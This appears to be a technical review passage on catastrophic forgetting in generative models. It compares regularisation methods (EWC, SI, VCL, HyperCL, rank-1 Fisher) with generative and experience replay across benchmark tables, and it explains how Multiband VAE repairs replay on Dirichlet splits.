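In the VAE experiments, each task also had a private encoder and a private "head", a small network that turned the code z into an intermediate representation. A network shared by all tasks then turned this representation into an image. Nguyen and colleagues chose this order because digits share strokes, and the head can select which strokes to use. When they tried the reverse, with the private part next to the image, information about the task tended to end up entirely in that part, and the tasks shared nothing useful.

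The experiments used two sequences of ten tasks with one character per task, the digits of MNIST in the first and the letters A to J in the second. Plain sequential training failed completely even with private heads, because it overwrote the shared network. EWC, SI and VCL all still generated the earlier characters. EWC did significantly worse than SI and got markedly worse between the first digit and the second. VCL matched or slightly beat SI, even though EWC and SI used a tuned regularisation strength.

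The private heads make this an easier test than it seems. The layer sizes imply that each head has about 276,000 weights and the shared network about 643,000. After ten tasks, the heads hold roughly four fifths of the decoder's weights, and later tasks don't change a head once it is trained. If a digit came back in a later task, its new images would train a new head and leave the old one unchanged.

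Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Bayesian Generative Regularization*, criticise VCL for treating the private and shared weights as independent. The best head depends on the shared layers, but VCL fixes each head after its task while the shared layers keep changing. Chen and colleagues studied classifiers, but the VAE version has the same weakness, since a fixed head feeds a decoder that keeps changing.

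### HyperCL

von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, moved the penalty from the weights to a network that produces them. In their method, which Deja and colleagues call HyperCL, a hypernetwork h takes a short learned vector e_t for task t and outputs all the weights of the model for that task. When a new task arrives, the penalty is

β / (T − 1) · Σ ‖h(e_t; Φ_old) − h(e_t; Φ)‖²

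where T is the number of tasks so far, the sum runs over the earlier ones, and Φ stands for the hypernetwork's own weights. These may change freely as long as the hypernetwork still outputs nearly the same model for each old vector. Checking this takes no old data, only the stored vectors and a copy of the old hypernetwork.

This comes close to keeping a separate, compressed model for each task. On a sequence of 100 shuffled-pixel tasks, the method's accuracy barely declined, while EWC became too rigid to reach high accuracy. Von Oswald and colleagues also used a hypernetwork to protect the VAE that supplied replayed images to a classifier, which outperformed ordinary generative replay on split MNIST. They acknowledge that backward transfer can only be weak, because the penalty holds the old solutions in place.

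Deja and colleagues found that VCL and HyperCL had about half the FID of EWC and SI on a class-incremental split of MNIST, but no advantage on a Dirichlet split.

### The diagonal shortcut

EWC, SI and VCL all describe importance with one number per weight. This ignores how weights work together, and an example with two weights is enough to show the cost. Let the old optimum be (0, 0) and the true Fisher matrix uuᵀ with u = (1, 1). The old loss is then

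½ (θ₁ + θ₂)²

so only the sum of the weights matters. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does no harm. The diagonal entries of uuᵀ are both 1, and the diagonal penalty is ½ (θ₁² + θ₂²), which resists movement in every direction equally. For this old task, EWC has turned into the L2 penalty.

Let the new loss be half the squared distance to the new task's optimum, with λ = 1. The table shows where training ends for two positions of that optimum.

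| New optimum | Penalty | Final weights | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | True | (2, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | Diagonal | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | True | (2/3, 2/3) | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| (2, 2) | Diagonal | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

When the new optimum is (2, −2), the model could learn the new task fully without raising the old loss, but the diagonal penalty stops it halfway. When the new optimum is (2, 2), the two weights move in the same direction and their effects on the old loss add up. The diagonal penalty leaves out this interaction, so the weights move too far and the old loss ends at 2, compared with 0.89 under a penalty that includes it.

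No single λ solves both problems. With λ = 2, the diagonal penalty gives the right answer for (2, 2), but for (2, −2) it stops even earlier, at (2/3, −2/3).

The error grows with the number of weights. It can be measured as the size of the difference between the two matrices (the square root of the sum of squared entries) divided by the size of the true matrix. If u consists of n ones, this relative error is √(1 − 1/n), which is 0.71 for two weights and 0.995 for a hundred. Replacing the Fisher matrix with zeros would give an error of 1.

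### A Fisher matrix with one direction

Diffusion models seem to come close to this extreme. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* examines their gradients and finds that one direction dominates the Fisher matrix, especially at late timesteps, when the image is nearly pure noise.

At high noise, the noise the network should predict is almost the same as its input, so the correct output is nearly a scaled copy of the input, whatever the original picture was. Correcting any remaining departure from this rule takes much the same change of weights for a shoe as for a coat. The gradients for different images therefore point in nearly the same direction, although their lengths differ.

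The paper's proof of this has a gap. It models the network at high noise as a matrix A that multiplies the noisy input x. The gradient for one input is then proportional to (A − γI)xxᵀ, where γ is the correct scaling factor and I is the identity matrix. The proof replaces xxᵀ with ‖x‖² times I. This is wrong for a single input, although the average of xxᵀ over many noise inputs is roughly proportional to I. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the image, so its gradient already averages over many patches, which may be why the measured gradients align anyway.

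If every gradient g is a multiple of the mean gradient μ, the Fisher matrix has rank 1:

F ≈ c μμᵀ, with c = E[(μᵀg)²] / ‖μ‖⁴

and the EWC penalty becomes

(λ/2) · c · (μᵀ(θ − θ_A))²

This penalises only movement along μ, as the true penalty does in the two-weight example. It needs about as much storage as the diagonal version, since μ has one entry per weight.

To check the approximation, the researchers trained a diffusion model on MNIST small enough for them to compute the full matrix. The largest eigenvalue was typically ten to a hundred times the second largest. The diagonal approximation had a relative error near 1 at every timestep, and the rank-1 approximation did better from the middle timesteps onwards. The pattern became clearer in larger models.

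In a VAE, the largest eigenvalue accounted for only about 50% of the total, compared with about 99% in the diffusion model at late timesteps. The share rose to 85% when the researchers reduced the weight of the VAE's Kullback–Leibler term to a thousandth. The rank-1 penalty may therefore not carry over to other kinds of generator.

### Class-incremental results

The rank-1 study tested both penalties on class-incremental splits, alone and together with the generative distillation of Masip and colleagues. MNIST and CIFAR-10 had five tasks of two classes each. ImageNet, reduced to 32×32 pixels, had 20 tasks of 50 classes. The diffusion model received the class label. The table gives the final FID averaged over all tasks, from three random seeds, and the forgetting score for ImageNet.

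| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 102.6 | 115.4 | 265.9 | 67.9 |
| Diagonal EWC | 62.2 | 128.6 | 86.1 | 34.2 |
| Rank-1 EWC | 65.2 | 120.0 | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Distillation | 10.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Distillation + diagonal EWC | 14.3 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Distillation + rank-1 EWC | 7.6 | 50.5 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| Joint training | 2.6 | 23.3 | 11.7 | – |

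Neither penalty worked well alone. On MNIST both improved on fine-tuning but remained far behind distillation, and on CIFAR-10 both scored worse than fine-tuning. On ImageNet both seem to beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, but something probably went wrong in the fine-tuning run. Subtracting forgetting from its final FID gives an average of 198 just after learning each task, although a model trained without a penalty should learn new tasks well.

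The same subtraction shows that the rank-1 penalty's advantage on ImageNet came from learning new tasks better. Just after each task, the average FID was 33.0 with the rank-1 penalty and 51.9 with the diagonal one. The rank-1 model then forgot slightly more than the diagonal model did. This fits the case of the new optimum at (2, −2), where the diagonal penalty blocks harmless learning.

The rank-1 penalty combined with distillation gave the best result on every dataset and nearly eliminated forgetting on MNIST, with a forgetting score of 0.6. On ImageNet, it reduced forgetting from 46.2 with distillation alone to 15.2, but the model learned new tasks less well, with an FID of 33.3 just after each task compared with 22.8. Adding the diagonal penalty to distillation worsened the final FID on all three datasets, so a penalty based on a poor estimate of weight importance can be worse than no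 penalty.

The researchers also tried approximations with two to five directions, and none beat the single mean gradient. However, they estimated those directions by a different, iterative procedure that may not have converged, so the extra directions may still help. Adding the rank-1 penalty to distillation increased training time on ImageNet only from about 64 hours to 70.

### Why a penalty alone fails

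Even the full Fisher matrix describes the old loss only near θ_A. The penalty can lead training to weights that suit both tasks if some exist nearby. If the new task's good solutions are all far away, training stops somewhere in between, where the model may do badly on both tasks.

Joint training shows that some weights suit all the tasks, but they may lie in a different low-loss region from θ_A. The penalty grows with distance from θ_A even where the true loss on the old task is low again, so it steers the model away from those weights.

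Replay doesn't have this problem, because it measures the loss on old examples at the model's current weights, so it can guide training to a solution that is far from the old weights but works for all the tasks. The penalty helps when the generated examples degrade, because it limits how far the model can drift with them.

### The trust-region version

Three of the same researchers developed the combination further in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026). They describe the EWC penalty as a soft version of a constraint. The model minimises its loss on the new task while staying inside a trust region, the set of weights for which

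Σ (θ − θ_i)ᵀ F_i (θ − θ_i) ≤ δ

where θ_i are the weights at the end of task i, F_i is that task's Fisher matrix and δ sets the size of the region. If the tasks' optima lie too far apart, the region contains no good solution for the new task. Replay is there to bring the solutions close enough together for the constraint to be useful.

The paper links this to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method for finding weights from which one gradient step gives good performance on a task. Let d be the model's displacement from an old optimum. Near that optimum, the gradient of the old loss is about Fd. Replay with weight β contributes βFd and the penalty contributes λFd, for a total of (β + λ)Fd. With step size s, the corresponding MAML gradient is (F − sF²)d. If F has rank 1 with eigenvalue ρ, then F² = ρF, and the MAML gradient becomes (1 − sρ)Fd. The two gradients point in the same direction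 as long as sρ is below 1.

By this argument, though, replay alone and the penalty alone also point in the same direction, since each contributes a multiple of Fd, so the derivation doesn't explain why the combination should work better than either alone. The penalty keeps the model close enough to the old optimum for the approximation to hold. In a robot-control model, it reduced movement along the first task's protected direction to about an eighth of the movement with replay alone.

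In the same model, replay deteriorated over the ten tasks. At first, the gradient from replayed data closely matched the one from real old data, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means the same direction). By the last three tasks, the similarity had fallen to 0.28.

The researchers tested the method on the first 500 ImageNet classes, split into ten tasks, and on ten robot-arm tasks such as hammering a nail and closing a window. In the robot tasks, a diffusion model generated the arm's movements. EWC refers here to the rank-1 version, and replay in the image tests refers to generative distillation.

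| Method | ImageNet: final FID | ImageNet: forgetting | Robot: success | Robot: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 86.2 | 50.4 | 17.9% | 73.0 |
| EWC | 77.2 | 41.2 | 17.6% | 73.7 |
| Replay | 53.4 | 18.2 | 85.3% | 8.2 |
| Trust region | 44.5 | 10.6 | 88.3% | 4.4 |

The penalty alone again helped little, and not at all on the robot tasks. The combination performed best on both benchmarks, and again when the researchers shuffled the task order. On ImageNet, two methods that explicitly use meta-learning did worse than fine-tuning, with FIDs of 142 and 173. The researchers attribute this to errors in the replayed images.

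The gain on the robot tasks depends heavily on λ. Replay alone had a success rate of 85.3%. Adding the penalty raised this by 3 points at the chosen λ of 12, but lowered it to 81.0% at λ = 5 and 84.8% at λ = 20. This pattern suggests that chance accounts for part of the gain.

The paper also measured how quickly the model recovered an old task after switching to a new one. On ImageNet, the trust-region model brought the first task's FID back to within 30% of its original value after all nine switches, each time in 55 training steps or fewer. Replay alone did so only after the first three switches. The trust-region model recovered to within 10% only after the first two. The FIDs of the fourth and sixth tasks never returned to within 30% of their original values.

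## Regularisation and replay compared on both kinds of split

Nearly all results so far come from splits whose tasks share no classes. Deja and colleagues ran eight earlier methods on class-incremental splits and on Dirichlet splits with α = 1. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every method a similar small VAE with nine fully connected layers and no class labels.

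EWC, SI, VCL and HyperCL restrict changes to the weights. Standard generative replay, Lifelong-VAE and Lifelong-VAEGAN replay generated examples. In Lifelong-VAE, a teacher model preserves the old data for a student that learns the new data, while Lifelong-VAEGAN generates the replayed images with a GAN. CURL adds components to the model as data arrive. The table gives the final FID (lower is better), averaged over three seeds, with the number of tasks in brackets. "CI" stands for class-incremental.

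| Method | MNIST: CI (5) | MNIST: Dirichlet (10) | Fashion-MNIST: CI (5) | Fashion-MNIST: Dirichlet (10) | Omniglot: CI (20) | Omniglot: Dirichlet (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 136 | 120 | 126 | 137 | 106 | 106 |
| SI | 129 | 153 | 134 | 140 | 115 | 140 |
| VCL | 68 | 127 | 104 | 138 | 122 | 127 |
| HyperCL | 62 | 148 | 108 | 155 | 98 | 115 |
| Generative replay | 120 | 254 | 96 | 133 | 74 | 92 |
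| Lifelong-VAE | 173 | 224 | 131 | 201 | 79 | 93 |
| Lifelong-VAEGAN | 48 | 131 | 78 | 108 | 71 | 63 |
| CURL | 107 | 181 | 86 | 83 | 31 | 26 |

### EWC and replay change places on MNIST

On the class-incremental split of MNIST, generative replay had an FID of 120 and EWC had an FID of 136. On the Dirichlet split, replay's FID more than doubled to 254, the worst of the eight, while EWC's fell to 120, the best of the eight. Replay mainly lost variety, as its recall fell from 87% to 65% and its precision from 79% to 70%. EWC's precision rose from 73% to 79%, and its recall hardly changed.

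Replay beat EWC on the other two Dirichlet splits, with an FID of 133 against 137 on Fashion-MNIST and 92 against 106 on Omniglot. The previous result is therefore not enough to conclude that regularisation copes better than replay when classes recur. Although the two FIDs were close on Fashion-MNIST, replay had clearly higher recall (43% against 22%) and precision (35% against 24%). On both datasets, replay also had a lower FID than SI, VCL and HyperCL.

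Replay also did better than most regularisation methods on data from CERN. Deja and colleagues divided 117,817 simulated detector responses into five tasks by the energy of the incoming particle. They label this split class-incremental, but the responses partly overlap from one task to the next. They scored the methods by the Wasserstein distance between real and generated signals, where lower is better. Replay scored 11.1, compared with 29.7 for EWC, 21.1 for SI and 24.3 for VCL. HyperCL, at 7.8, was the only regularisation method that did better than replay.

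On all three image datasets, replay performed worse relative to EWC when classes recurred. Its lead shrank from 30 points to 4 on Fashion-MNIST and from 32 to 14 on Omniglot, and on MNIST a 16-point lead became a 134-point deficit. But this pattern doesn't hold for all regularisation methods, since replay's lead over SI grew from 41 to 48 points on Omniglot, and its lead over HyperCL grew from 12 to 22 on Fashion-MNIST.

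Replay's collapse on MNIST is probably related to how the VAE handled the digits it generated for replay. In the three-task example with ones, zeros and twos, Deja and colleagues saw the replay model turn some old digits into digits from the new task before it learned to tell them apart, even though it received the task index. Lifelong-VAEGAN, which replays sharper images, scored 131 on the same Dirichlet split, about half standard replay's score. Deja and colleagues' own method, Multiband VAE, also uses replay and did far better than all eight other methods, so replaying generated data doesn't always fail on this split. It remains unclear why standard replay failed so badly on MNIST but not on Fashion-MNIST.

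EWC's score of 120 is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark has no results for plain sequential training. Part of the improvement may come from the recurring classes rather than from the penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, EWC seems to have protected very little. It scored 25% in both precision and recall on the class-incremental split, whereas a model that generated its last task perfectly and nothing else would average 20% on both measures over five tasks with no overlap.

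### Are Dirichlet splits harder?

Deja and colleagues conclude that Dirichlet splits are harder for most existing methods. The first four columns of the table seem to support this, since FID is higher on the Dirichlet split in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The exceptions are EWC on MNIST and CURL on Fashion-MNIST. However, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each had five class-incremental tasks and ten Dirichlet tasks, so the number of tasks changed along with the type of split.

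Using ten tasks instead of five makes the test harder in several ways. If the tasks together use all of MNIST, each contains about 6,000 training images instead of 12,000. Under generative replay, the model copies the first task nine times instead of four. The latest task also counts for less of the average score. If a model always scores 10 on its latest task and 150 on every earlier one, its average is 122 over five tasks and 136 over ten, although it forgets just as much in both cases.

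The FID also tends to be too high when computed from few images, because random errors in the means and covariances add to the distance. MNIST has 10,000 test images, or about 2,000 per task with five tasks and 1,000 with ten.

Omniglot is the only dataset with a matched comparison, at 20 tasks for both splits. In Deja and colleagues' results, five of the eight earlier methods did worse on the Dirichlet split than on the class-incremental one, although they write that it was harder for almost all of them. The five were SI, VCL, HyperCL, generative replay and Lifelong-VAE, and VCL only went from 122 to 127. EWC stayed at 106, while CURL improved from 31 to 26 and Lifelong-VAEGAN from 71 to 63. SI's precision fell from 64% to 18%, which looks more like failed training than an effect of the split.

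They also ran Omniglot with five class-incremental tasks, which makes it possible to compare the effect of the number of tasks with that of the type of split. Here are the FIDs for EWC and three replay methods:

| Method | CI, 5 tasks | CI, 20 tasks | Dirichlet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 46 | 106 | 106 |
| Generative replay | 45 | 74 | 92 |
| Lifelong-VAE | 49 | 79 | 93 |
| Lifelong-VAEGAN | 31 | 71 | 63 |

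Increasing the number of tasks from 5 to 20 raised the FID of all eight methods, by 44 points on average. Changing the split type at 20 tasks raised it by only 8 points on average. The number of tasks could therefore explain much of the apparent difficulty of the Dirichlet splits of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The number of tasks is a less likely explanation for the reversal between EWC and replay. On Omniglot, the two methods performed about equally with five class-incremental tasks, and replay did much better with 20. Replay also beat EWC in two class-incremental sequences of ten tasks that joined MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, by 99 to 119 with Fashion-MNIST first and by 111 to 133 with MNIST first. More tasks alone therefore seem to favour replay over EWC.

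Deja and colleagues also varied how similar the tasks were while keeping their number at ten. They divided CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of celebrity faces, into ten classes by features such as hair colour, baldness and hats, then made Dirichlet splits with α = 1 and α = 100. The table compares generative replay with a separate VAE for each task. A single VAE trained on all the data at once scored 88.

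| Method | CI, 5 tasks | Dirichlet, α = 1, 10 tasks | Dirichlet, α = 100, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 103 | 105 | 109 |
| Generative replay | 105 | 109 | 102 |

At α = 100, every task resembles a random tenth of the dataset, so a method that fully reused its knowledge from earlier tasks should come close to joint training. Replay closed 7 points of the 21-point gap between the separate models and joint training. On the other two splits, it did slightly worse than the separate models. Replay was more useful when the tasks were more alike, but even with nearly identical tasks it made poor use of the extra data.

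### Limits of the benchmark

The scores for CURL and Lifelong-VAE are not directly comparable with those for the other six methods. These two models don't use the task index to choose what to generate, so Deja and colleagues compared their samples with the whole test set, which a model can match without separating the images by task. They scored the other six methods on each task separately and averaged the results.

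For these two methods, though, the comparison between splits is cleaner, because both splits use the same test set. For the other six, the test images for each task change with the split. With 20 Omniglot tasks, CURL did slightly better on the Dirichlet split and Lifelong-VAE did worse, so it is unclear which split is harder.

The tables report averages over three seeds without any measure of spread. This matters more for Dirichlet splits because the split is random. At α = 1, one draw may spread the threes across several tasks, and another may put nearly all of them in one task. A difference as small as that between 133 and 137 could easily be due to chance.

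The benchmark also leaves out experience replay, which would have shown whether a few real examples help when classes recur. Its VAEs were weak even by the standards of the time. The jointly trained VAE had an FID of 88 on CelebA, which left replay little room for improvement, while a GAN that Deja and colleagues trained jointly on the same dataset for *Adapt & Align* reached 19. The follow-up paper repeats the same scores for the eight earlier methods, so it isn't an independent check on them.

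### The type of generator matters

A benchmark built on VAEs may put generative replay at a disadvantage. Lesort and colleagues compared regularisation, generative replay and experience replay in six types of generator, using ten tasks of one class each and eight seeds. Experience replay kept ten images per class and duplicated them until every class had the same number. For each of four generators, the table gives the percentage of real images correctly labelled by a classifier trained on that generator's samples.

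| Generator | MNIST: EWC | MNIST: experience replay | MNIST: generative replay | Fashion-MNIST: EWC | Fashion-MNIST: experience replay | Fashion-MNIST: generative replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 20.3 | 82.7 | 95.8 | 22.2 | 65.3 | 81.5 |
| GAN with class label | 11.5 | 66.1 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 57.1 | 73.0 |
| VAE | 34.9 | 93.0 | 79.4 | 17.7 | 76.0 | 54.5 |
| VAE with class label | 13.4 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 11.0 | 71.7 | 68.7 |

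Generative replay worked best for the GANs, and experience replay worked best for the VAEs. Two other GAN variants followed the same pattern as the GANs in the table. Lesort and colleagues attribute the difference partly to sample quality, since VAEs produce blurrier images and generative replay passes the blur on. They estimate that generative replay with the plain GAN was equivalent to storing about 100 images per class.

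Experience replay made the GANs unstable. Across seeds, the plain GAN's accuracy on MNIST had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, against 0.6 for the VAE. When the real examples of a class are the same ten images repeated, the discriminator can recognise them too easily, which makes the generator harder to train. A VAE has no discriminator and is trained to reconstruct each image, so the repetition affects it less.

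EWC did about as badly as plain sequential training in every model. Some of its scores are misleadingly high because the generators without class labels needed a separate classifier to label their samples. The classifier can label a blurry nine as a four, which makes the samples seem more varied than they are. For this reason, the VAE reached 39.0% on MNIST after plain sequential training, although it could generate only the last digit.

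Giving each task only one digit also put EWC at a disadvantage. The class label then never changes during a task, so the Fisher information cannot show which weights link the label to the image. When Lesort and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with two digits per task, EWC prevented forgetting in the GAN with class labels. When the first task had two digits and each later task had one, EWC protected only the first two digits. A Dirichlet task usually contains several classes, so a split with one class per task can make EWC look worse than it would on data where classes recur.

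The choice of score can also change the ranking. Wu and colleagues measure the share of samples that a classifier recognises as the requested class. By this score, the GAN with class labels did better on Fashion-MNIST with experience replay (92.4%) than with generative replay (90.0%). By the score in the table above, it did much worse with experience replay (57.1%) than with generative replay (73.0%). The GAN had memorised its few stored images, which a classifier easily recognises but which are poor data for training a new classifier.

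### EWC can beat replay without recurring classes

Zhang and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on ordinary class-incremental splits and found that EWC had a lower (better) FID than both experience replay and generative replay on all six datasets. On MNIST, for example, EWC scored 54.7, experience replay 87.9 and generative replay 113.4. The reversal that Deja and colleagues saw on MNIST is therefore not specific to Dirichlet splits.

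Where EWC beat generative replay, it was mostly because replay did badly. Plain sequential training scored 61.0 on MNIST, so EWC's penalty helped little there, and on the bird and car datasets EWC did worse than plain training. With a diffusion model, EWC's FID on MNIST was 158.2, worse than both plain training and replay. It beat replay on flowers, birds and cars, but so did plain training.

The researchers tried eight penalty strengths between 0.001 and 10,000, so a badly chosen strength probably doesn't explain these results. Memory Aware Synapses, a related method that measures a weight's importance by the size of its gradient, nearly eliminated forgetting in the diffusion model on flowers and cars. But the model could hardly learn the later tasks, so its final FIDs were 213 and 282, worse than the 103 and 43 from plain training.

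The same benchmark shows that a model can benefit from earlier tasks even when no class recurs. Separate diffusion models for each task scored 4.1 on MNIST, slightly better than joint training. On cars, they scored 202, while a single model with plain sequential training did much better, scoring 43, because it could build on similar cars from earlier tasks. Each separate model had to learn from scratch on about 600 images. The benefit of reuse therefore depends on how similar the images are and how many each task has, as well as whether class labels recur.

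### Newer models on recurring data

No published study appears to compare regularisation with replay in diffusion models on a Dirichlet split. Zając et al. and Masip et al. used only class-incremental splits, as did *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*. Zhang et al. left splits with uneven classes to future work, and Lesort et al. did the same with smoother transitions between tasks.

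The closest evidence comes from biology. Palma and colleagues trained flow-matching models to predict how switching off a gene changes the activity of other genes in a cell. The models learned from three human cell lines, then from a fourth. Both tasks involved the same 2,023 genes but different cells.

They compared replay with two ways of limiting how much the model changes. Gradual fine-tuning penalises differences between the new model's outputs and the old model's, with a weight that falls to zero during training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the update to a small number of added parameters. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 is perfect. The last column covers gene and cell line combinations missing from the training data, although the model had trained on the same gene in other cell lines.

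| Method | New cell line | Old cell lines | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.616 | 0.214 | 0.353 |
| Gradual fine-tuning | 0.616 | 0.226 | 0.361 |
| LoRA | 0.608 | 0.264 | 0.382 |
| Generative replay | 0.613 | 0.588 | 0.400 |
| Experience replay | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.401 |

All the methods learned the new cell line about equally well, but only replay kept its accuracy on the old ones. The unseen combinations of gene and cell line test whether the model can apply what it learned about a gene in other cell lines to one where it has never seen that gene switched off. Replay did best here too, but the differences between methods were much smaller. LoRA came close to replay, even though it had lost most of its accuracy on the old cell lines.

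Generative replay did less well over a longer sequence. In a second experiment, the model learned how immune cells respond to 90 signalling proteins, first from eight blood donors and then from four more, one at a time. The final correlation for the original donors was 0.31 to 0.40 with generative replay, depending on its settings, 0.43 to 0.45 with trajectory replay, and about 0.06 with plain sequential training. Freezing the main network and the earlier inputs gave the highest correlation for the original donors, 0.49, but only 0.23 for the later donors, compared with about 0.52 for trajectory replay.

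On Palma and colleagues' class-incremental image splits, the same two ways of limiting change, gradual fine-tuning and LoRA, gave almost no improvement over plain sequential training. On Fashion-MNIST, their best versions had FIDs of 65.1 and 66.2 respectively, compared with 64.6 for plain training and 35.0 for generative replay with tuned weights. Replay therefore performed best on both kinds of data, but Palma and colleagues did not test EWC or SI.

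## Models that align new data with old

On the Dirichlet split of MNIST, standard generative replay ended with an FID of 254. Deja and colleagues reduced this to 41 with Multiband VAE, which still uses replay but trains on each new task in two steps. A small VAE first learns the new data alone. The main model then learns to generate this data alongside everything it could generate before.

Multiband VAE takes its name from radio, where stations broadcast on separate frequency bands to avoid interference. The codes of each task form a band. Bands should overlap where two tasks contain the same kind of image and stay apart where their content differs.

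### Multiband VAE step by step

The three-task MNIST example (ones, then zeros, then twos with some new ones) shows how the method works. Suppose the model has finished the first two tasks and is starting the third.

In local training, a new VAE trains only on the images of task 3, with the usual VAE loss. Its encoder gives each image x a code λ. Task 1 had only this local training, and its decoder became the main model's "global" decoder. Later tasks need only the encoder from the local VAE, to supply codes for the new images. The local VAE is deleted at the end of the task.

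Every local VAE spreads its codes around zero, so the same code can represent the digit 1 in task 1 and the digit 0 in task 2. A small network, the translator T, takes a code and its task index and outputs a position z in a space that all tasks share. The global decoder D turns z into an image without receiving the task index. For MNIST, a code has 12 values and z has 384.

The translator first trains for five epochs (passes over the data) while the global decoder stays frozen. Its training pairs come from two sources. For the new task k, they are real images x with their codes λ from the local encoder. For each earlier task i, they are random codes ξ with the images x̃ that a frozen copy of the translator and decoder generates from them. In the notation of Deja and colleagues, in the later *Adapt & Align*, the loss is

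Σ ‖x̃ᵢ − D(T(ξ, i))‖² + ‖x_k − D(T(λ, k))‖²

with the sum running over the earlier tasks. Since the decoder cannot change, the translator can only reduce the error on a new one by sending its code to a region where the decoder already draws ones. This is how the new ones end up next to those from task 1 without any labels. No region produces twos yet, so their codes go wherever the decoder's output is least wrong.

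The translator and the global decoder then train jointly on the same loss. This lets the decoder learn to draw twos, while the replayed pairs preserve the zeros and the digit ones from earlier tasks. Batches grow with the number of tasks to make room for replay, up to five times the usual size by task 10.

**Replacing old samples.** During joint training, some of the replayed images become unnecessary because the new task contains real images of the same kind. To find them, the method compares positions in the shared space. If z belongs to a replayed image and z_q to a real one, their cosine similarity is

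cos(z, z_q) = z · z_q / (‖z‖ ‖z_q‖)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction from the origin and 0 when they are at right angles. The method finds the real image with the highest similarity to each replayed one. If the similarity is at least γ, the real image replaces the replayed image as the training target. The code ξ and the old task index stay the same.

A request for an image from task 1 can therefore produce an image of a one that the model learned from task 3. The cosine test also removes the degraded copies that standard replay would keep. Each replacement keeps the old code and index, so the share of ones in task 1 doesn't change.

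The default threshold is γ = 0.9, which allows an angle of about 26 degrees. This is strict because in 384 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.05 away from zero. But trained positions are not random, and a wrong match would replace a zero with a one, causing the forgetting that replay is supposed to prevent. Several old codes can also match the same real image, which could reduce variety. Deja and colleagues used 0.95 for Dirichlet splits. For class-incremental splits they used 1, which in practice turns replacement off. They found that 0.9 worked about as well.

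After the three tasks, the images of ones from tasks 1 and 3 shared a region of the space, and the zeros and twos each had their own. To generate an image, the user draws a task index and a random code and passes them through the translator and the decoder. The method keeps only these two networks between tasks, so its size stays constant, but it must be told when a new task begins.

### Binary codes

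Multiband VAE also changes the codes. When a VAE trains on several classes, it tends to use some code values to separate them. In a model trained on zeros and ones, Deja and colleagues found two values that did this instead of following the standard normal distribution. Random codes from that distribution often fell between the classes, and the decoder turned them into hybrids of a zero and a one. Under replay, the next model would learn these hybrids as if they were old data.

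Adding a few values that can only be 0 or 1 remedies this. In the same experiment with four such values, the first one now separated the two digits, and the continuous values described features such as stroke width and slant. To generate new images, the method samples each binary value according to its average frequency in the training data.

### Scores on the benchmark splits

The table gives final FIDs for Multiband VAE and for the best of the eight earlier methods on each split. The fully connected version of Multiband VAE has an architecture similar to the earlier methods', and the convolutional version uses layers better suited to images. "CI" stands for class-incremental, and the number of tasks is in brackets.

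| Split | Best earlier method | Multiband VAE | Convolutional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CI (5) | 48 (Lifelong-VAEGAN) | 24 | 23 |
| MNIST, Dirichlet (10) | 120 (EWC) | 41 | 30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CI (5) | 78 (Lifelong-VAEGAN) | 61 | 56 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Dirichlet (10) | 83 (CURL) | 82 | 77 |
| Omniglot, CI (20) | 31 (CURL) | 33 | 24 |
| Omniglot, Dirichlet (20) | 26 (CURL) | 41 | 24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, then MNIST (10) | 81 (VCL) | 51 | 49 |
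| MNIST, then Fashion-MNIST (10) | 79 (VCL) | 49 | 49 |

Multiband VAE's advantage is large on MNIST and on the joined datasets. On the Dirichlet split of Fashion-MNIST, Multiband VAE and CURL have nearly the same FID, although Multiband VAE has higher precision (62% against 46%) and recall (65% against 56%). On Omniglot, CURL beats the fully connected version of Multiband VAE on both splits.

These scores do not show that the model benefits when classes recur. On Omniglot, where both splits have 20 tasks, the FID was worse on the Dirichlet split (41) than on the class-incremental split (33). With convolutional layers, it was 24 on both.

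On the joined datasets, the model shares some features between digits and clothes, even though they have no classes in common. When Deja and colleagues changed only the task index, codes that gave thick, bold digits also gave thick, dark clothes.

### Where the improvement comes from

Deja and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time on the Dirichlet split of MNIST.

| Version | FID |
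|---|---|
| Generative replay | 254 |
| + two-step training | 64 |
| + translator | 53 |
| + binary codes | 44 |
| + replacement of old samples | 41 |
| + convolutional layers | 30 |

Two-step training accounts for 190 of the 213 points between plain replay and the full method with the original architecture. Replacement, the part designed specifically for classes that return, accounts for three points, which could be chance with only three seeds. Each part's measured contribution also depends on the order in which the parts are added, since a part added last has less left to improve.

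Multiband VAE is therefore more a repair of generative replay than an alternative to it. The repair may work because of how the training pairs are formed. In an ordinary VAE with replay, the encoder gives each old image a new code, so the model can rearrange all its old codes while learning the new task. This is consistent with the three-task example, in which the replay model turned old digits into new ones. In Multiband VAE, each replayed image keeps the code that produced it, and the loss penalises any change in the decoder's output for that code. Replay alignment and generative distillation use the same idea, and both also improved on standard replay.

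How much the full method improves on plain replay depends on how badly replay had failed. On the Dirichlet splits of Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, plain replay scored 133 and 92, and the full method was 51 points better on both. There is no similar breakdown for those datasets, so it is unclear whether two-step training would account for most of the improvement there too.

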